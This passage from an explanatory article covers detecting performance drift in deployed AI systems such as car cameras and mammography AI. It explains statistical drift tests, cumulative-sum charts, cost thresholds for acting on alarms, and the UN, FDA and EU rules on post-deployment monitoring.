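This limit shrinks as the sets grow. The last column below shows how far a bell curve has to shift to produce a gap equal to the limit.

| Pictures in each set | Alarm when D exceeds | Corresponding shift, in standard deviations |
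|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.0061 | 0.015 |

The test measures how sure one can be that something changed, even if the change is harmless. It can miss a sizeable loss of contrast with 100 pictures, but with 100,000 it raises an alarm over a shift so small that it is very unlikely to affect any detector.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared many versions of such tests on image collections that the researchers had deliberately altered, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing classes. A picture has too many pixels to test one by one, so each version first reduced it to fewer numbers. The version that worked best on average tested the class probabilities that an already trained classifier assigned to the pictures. The tests also detected a shift between the unaltered training and test parts of MNIST,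 a collection of handwritten digits. Many of the most unusual examples were sixes, which leaned slightly differently in the two parts. The shift was real, but the researchers' separate check for harm found none, so an engineer responding to the alarm would have looked for a fault that didn't exist.

Those shifts were mostly artificial. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19. They found that a model's measured performance poorly indicated whether its inputs had changed, and that the ability of drift tests to detect a change depended heavily on the number of images. A hospital therefore can't use performance measurements and drift tests as substitutes for each other.

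Operators can reduce harmless alarms by requiring a minimum size of D as well as statistical significance, and by comparing rainy days only with other rainy days. Repeated tests also need a correction, because a test with a 5% error rate that runs every day will raise a false alarm about every 20 days. Thirty video frames from one second show nearly the same street, so 100,000 frames from a single drive contain far less independent evidence than the formula assumes.

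### Adding up small deviations

A two-sample test judges a batch of pictures at once. For a signal that arrives reading by reading, the cumulative-sum chart is often more practical. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting goods in factories. Each reading x gives the distance from the baseline in standard deviations, with a positive sign for changes in the direction that causes concern. The chart keeps a running sum:

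S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

Subtracting the allowance k at each step keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up in the sum S. S never falls below zero, so a long period of good performance can't offset a later fault. An alarm goes off when S rises above the limit h.

Suppose k = 0.5 and h = 4, and a film on the lens shifts every reading by exactly 1. Each reading then adds 0.5 to the sum, which reaches the limit of 4 on the eighth reading and exceeds it on the ninth, setting off the alarm. Real readings scatter around the shifted value, so the alarm may come earlier or later. On average, it takes a little more than eight readings. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to catch.

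The choice of h trades speed against false alarms. These are approximate averages for independent readings that follow a bell curve:

| Alarm rule | Readings between false alarms | Readings until it detects a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 2.75 | 340 | 25 |
| Cumulative sum, h = 4 | 340 | 8 |
| Cumulative sum, h = 5 | 940 | 10 |

At the same rate of false alarms, the chart detects the small shift three times as fast as a limit on single readings. Both detect a large, sudden fault, such as mud over half the lens, within a reading or two. With one reading a day, a false alarm every 340 readings is about one a year, which a single hospital can easily tolerate. An operator with 1,000 cameras would get about three a day, and raising h to 5 would reduce this to about one.

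The chart would have detected the change in Aberdeen quickly. Each X-ray unit there examined about 70 women a week. If the AI normally recalls 10% of them, the weekly rate would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points from chance alone. After the update, the monthly rate never fell below 23.8%, which is 3.8 standard deviations above normal, so the sum would probably have passed 4 in the first or second week. A rise from 10% to 13.6% would have taken about two months to detect. These figures are optimistic, because real recall rates vary by more than chance. A second chart is needed to add up downward shifts, since an AI that suddenly recalls fewer women may be missing cancers.

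Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested charts of this kind on X-ray images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues simulated a hospital that sends 100 chest X-rays a day to an AI, occasionally including an image of the wrong kind. When the share of wrong images rose from 0–1% to 3–5%, their method detected the change within two days, with few false alarms. The result shows that a chart can detect a change quickly once a suitable signal exists. It is weaker evidence about subtle scanner updates, because a slight change in sharpness is much harder to recognise than an image of the wrong body part.

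A week of fog can shift every reading in the same direction and set off the alarm even though the camera is fine. To avoid this, the operator can calculate x from the difference between the observed detection rate and the rate the Bayesian monitor predicts for that weather.

### When acting is worth its cost

An alarm only makes a fault more likely. Let p be the probability, after the alarm, that the system is degraded. Let L be the loss that an action would avoid if it is, and c the cost of the action, which the operator pays either way. Doing nothing has an expected extra loss of p · L, so acting is cheaper when

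p · L > c, or p > c / L

Suppose that driving with a dirty lens leads to a loss of 500 units, while cleaning the lens loses 1 unit and withdrawing the car from service loses 50. Cleaning is then worthwhile if the probability that the lens is dirty exceeds 1/500, or 0.2%, while withdrawing the car is worthwhile only if it exceeds 10%. Cleaning may therefore be justified even when the lens is almost certainly clean.

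L is the loss that this particular action avoids before the next chance to act. Washing can't fix a scratch, so if only half of the likely faults are dirt, washing avoids a loss of 250 on average and the threshold doubles to 0.4%. The cost of acting can also depend on the situation, since stopping is dangerous in a motorway lane but not in a depot.

Operators usually have options besides washing and withdrawal, and a milder option changes the threshold for a harsher one. Suppose driving the car slowly costs 10 and would avoid 400 of the 500.

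| Choice | Cost | Loss avoided if degraded | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the lens, if the fault is dirt | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Drive slowly instead of normally | 10 | 400 | 2.5% |
| Withdraw the car instead of driving slowly | 40 more | 100 more | 40% |

Withdrawal was justified at probabilities above 10% when the alternative was to drive on as before. When the alternative is to drive slowly, the threshold rises to 40%, because withdrawal costs 40 more and avoids only another 100 in losses. Many systems have only a normal mode and an off switch, so their operators face the harder choice between continuing as normal and shutting down more often than necessary.

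The probability has to be brought up to date after each step. Suppose the chance of dirt is 9% and the chance of a scratch 3%. The car washes its lens, which removes any dirt, and takes another contrast reading. A scratched lens gives a poor reading 90% of the time and an unscratched one 5% of the time. If the reading is still poor, the probability of a scratch is

0.03 × 0.9 / (0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.05) ≈ 36%

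This falls between 2.5% and 40%, so the car should drive slowly until somebody can inspect the lens. If the reading is good, the probability drops to about 0.3% and the car can drive normally. The wash is therefore a diagnostic test as well as a repair, but only if the operator takes the second reading before resetting the alarm.

### Ignored alarms and losses without a price

The rule assumes that people respond to alarms, and they respond less when most alarms are false. In *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, cited estimates that 85% to 99% of alarm signals needed no clinical action. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related events over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. The alarms came from bedside devices such as heart monitors, but staff who respond to alarms about an AI system would face the same problem.

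A more sensitive alarm can therefore lead to fewer repairs. Suppose 100 cameras are degraded. A cautious alarm detects 80 of them and technicians follow up 90% of its warnings, so they deal with 72. A more sensitive alarm detects 95, but it gives so many false warnings that technicians follow up only 50% of them all, and they deal with about 48 of the degraded cameras. Graded responses also help, because the driver gets a warning only when the driver needs to do something. A washer can start without a warning, and a mild loss of contrast can go into the workshop's log.

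Nobody can say exactly how large a loss an injured pedestrian or a late cancer diagnosis is, but a range is sometimes enough. If the loss could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 units, the probability above which washing the lens is worthwhile lies between 0.01% and 1%, so an operator can wash it on the slightest suspicion without a more exact estimate. The threshold for withdrawal lies between 0.5% and 50%, so that decision does depend on the estimate.

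Every threshold implies a judgement about how much false alarms matter relative to missed cases, even if nobody states it. Aberdeen's new thresholds implied that avoiding some recalls outweighed flagging the cancers the AI no longer flagged. That judgement is easier to defend while two human readers still look at every image.

The party that pays for an intervention often isn't the one harmed by a failure to intervene. A robotaxi company loses income whenever it takes a car off the road, while most of the harm from a missed pedestrian falls on the pedestrian. If the company counts only its own costs, it will set its thresholds too high. This is a good reason for outside rules, even though a regulator can't put a monetary value on the harm any more accurately than the company can.

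### What the rules require

The main rules on cars come from the United Nations, whose vehicle regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries. For medical AI, the FDA's change control plans and Article 72 of the EU's AI Act are the most relevant. They differ in how much they leave to the manufacturer:

| Rule and status in late 2026 | Who must detect | Who must act | How fast | Numbers |
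|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157, in force | The car | The car, and the driver after a handover | Handover request at once, stronger warning within 4 seconds, stop after 10 seconds at the earliest | For handover and detection range, none for the state of a lens |
| Draft UN Regulation No. 185, not yet in force | The car, and the manufacturer across its fleet | Both | Largely depends on the manufacturer's safety case | No general performance figures |
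| FDA change control plans, optional | The manufacturer, as its plan lays down | The manufacturer | As its plan lays down | The manufacturer proposes them and the FDA reviews them |
| EU AI Act, Article 72, high-risk duties postponed | The provider, partly with users' data | The provider, and users who see a risk | Correction at once, report of a serious incident within 15 days at most | No accuracy limit |

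### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorways and similar roads and the driver may do something else. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to it. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amended version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), allows up to 130 km/h.

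The regulation defines a sensor's detection range as the distance at which the system reliably recognises a target, allowing for deterioration over the life of the vehicle. The car has to check this range continuously, and its top speed depends on the current range, because it must always be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. The original version required a forward range of at least 46 metres at up to 60 km/h. The regulation sets no limit on how much dirt a lens may carry, which makes sense because the same dirt can ruin one detector's performance without harming another's.

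The regulation gives an example of a self-check, which is to confirm that the system has detected an object at the declared range at least once since the car started. This would catch a blind camera but not a weak one. A detector that recognises only half of the objects at that distance still has a 97% chance of passing if it meets five of them.

When the car detects a failure that prevents it from meeting the requirements, it must immediately ask the driver to take over. Bad weather leads to the same request, so the car doesn't have to distinguish fog from a dirty lens. The request must be visible and also audible or tangible. Within four seconds it must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it may start doing so only after ten seconds. It is normally meant to brake at no more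 than 4 metres per second squared.

During those ten seconds the car keeps driving with the impaired sensor. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres before it starts to brake and another 163 metres before it stops. It may slow down earlier, and it must still brake hard if it detects an imminent collision. A severe failure allows it to begin the stop at once, but a single sensor failure counts as severe only if something else also affects safety. Mud that suddenly covers the main camera is therefore hard to handle, and a second kind of sensor is valuable mainly because the car can rely on it until it stops.

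Most of the deadlines start when the car detects the problem. The regulation requires performance checks "at all times" but doesn't limit how long the car can take to detect glare after it first appears. NHTSA asked Tesla about this delay in investigation EA26002. In countries that apply the UN rules, though, driver-supervised systems like Tesla's fall under a different regulation, No. 171 (text on EUR-Lex), which leaves the driver responsible throughout.

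### New UN rules without fixed pass marks

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a framework for cars that can drive without any human backup (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It consists of GTR No. 26, a global technical regulation that countries write into their own law, and UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's approvals. Regulation No. 185 is still legally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

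According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the two texts rely less on tests with fixed pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in use, and safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe). The law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly notes that the draft global regulation requires the car to detect and respond to relevant objects but sets no objective, quantitative performance requirement that defines success. Manufacturers must also monitor their cars continuously after sale and report on the cars' performance, according to UN News (2026). This monitoring could reveal slow wear across a fleet that would go undetected in any single car.

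*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, summarizes what the UN's global technical regulation on automated driving systems requires when a car can't continue driving itself. If the car relies on a person as backup, it must confirm that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, or the car has no such backup, it must put itself in a "mitigated risk condition", usually a safe stop.

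According to summaries of working papers on GlobalAutoRegs, important details were still undecided in October 2026. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group want the car to go straight to the safe stop if there isn't enough time for a handover. This would address the weakness of a fixed waiting time. Britain has listed questions about when a car may use its automated functions again after such a stop. Under Regulation No. 157, the driver must first restart the engine and the car must pass its self-check.

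The European Commission presented possible early indicators of danger for the monitoring duty. In a collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. Such indicators don't require labeled images, but if the car calculates the distance from the same dirty camera that failed to detect the vehicle ahead, its records won't show a near-crash.

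Diagnosis may also become harder when a single AI model does everything from perception to steering. Japan has proposed reviewing the rules for such systems because investigators may be unable to trace the cause of an accident within the model. Engineers can still check the camera with a test card, but there may be no separate detector whose misses they could count.

The United States has no comparable binding duty for automated driving yet. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may cover continuous safety monitoring, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

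### Approval in advance for medical AI

In the United States, a manufacturer that changes an approved medical AI may need a new FDA review, and the old thresholds keep producing wrong results during that review. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers get certain changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that the manufacturer use the plan to describe the changes, set out how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

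For a mammography AI, the planned change could be recalibration after an X-ray software update. The plan might require a test on images from 200 women with cancer and 4,000 without, and allow a new threshold only if the AI still catches at least 85% of the cancers. These figures are invented. The FDA doesn't prescribe figures, but it accepts or rejects the ones the manufacturer proposes. If the new threshold fails the test, the manufacturer can't use the plan to introduce it.

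The plan is voluntary and covers changes to the AI. It doesn't oblige the maker of the X-ray unit to tell the AI company about an update, and an unreported update won't trigger recalibration. The FDA's general reporting rules help only in serious cases. A manufacturer must normally report within 30 days a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. A gradual rise in unnecessary patient recalls would rarely qualify.

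The FDA addressed this gap in a consultation titled *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, which ran from 30 September to 1 December 2025. The agency asked which measures hospitals and manufacturers use, where their data come from, what triggers a closer look and who then responds. The consultation imposed no obligations, and the agency said it was not announcing new policy.

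### Europe's postponed monitoring duty

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its manufacturer, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The provider chooses which signals to monitor, where to set the alarm limits and how often to check, in proportion to the risk. Under other articles, the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and correct, disable or withdraw a system that no longer complies. A hospital or company that uses the system must monitor it according to those instructions. If the hospital or company has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

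These duties will apply later than the EU first planned. An amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The delay matters less than it seems for most of these systems. The AI Act leaves approved cars to vehicle law, so Article 72 doesn't apply to them directly. The EU's medical device regulation already requires manufacturers to gather and analyse performance data, and generally to report serious incidents within 15 days. That regulation doesn't set a limit for shifts in an AI's scores either, so the manufacturer of a mammography AI still has to choose its own alarm limit and justify it.
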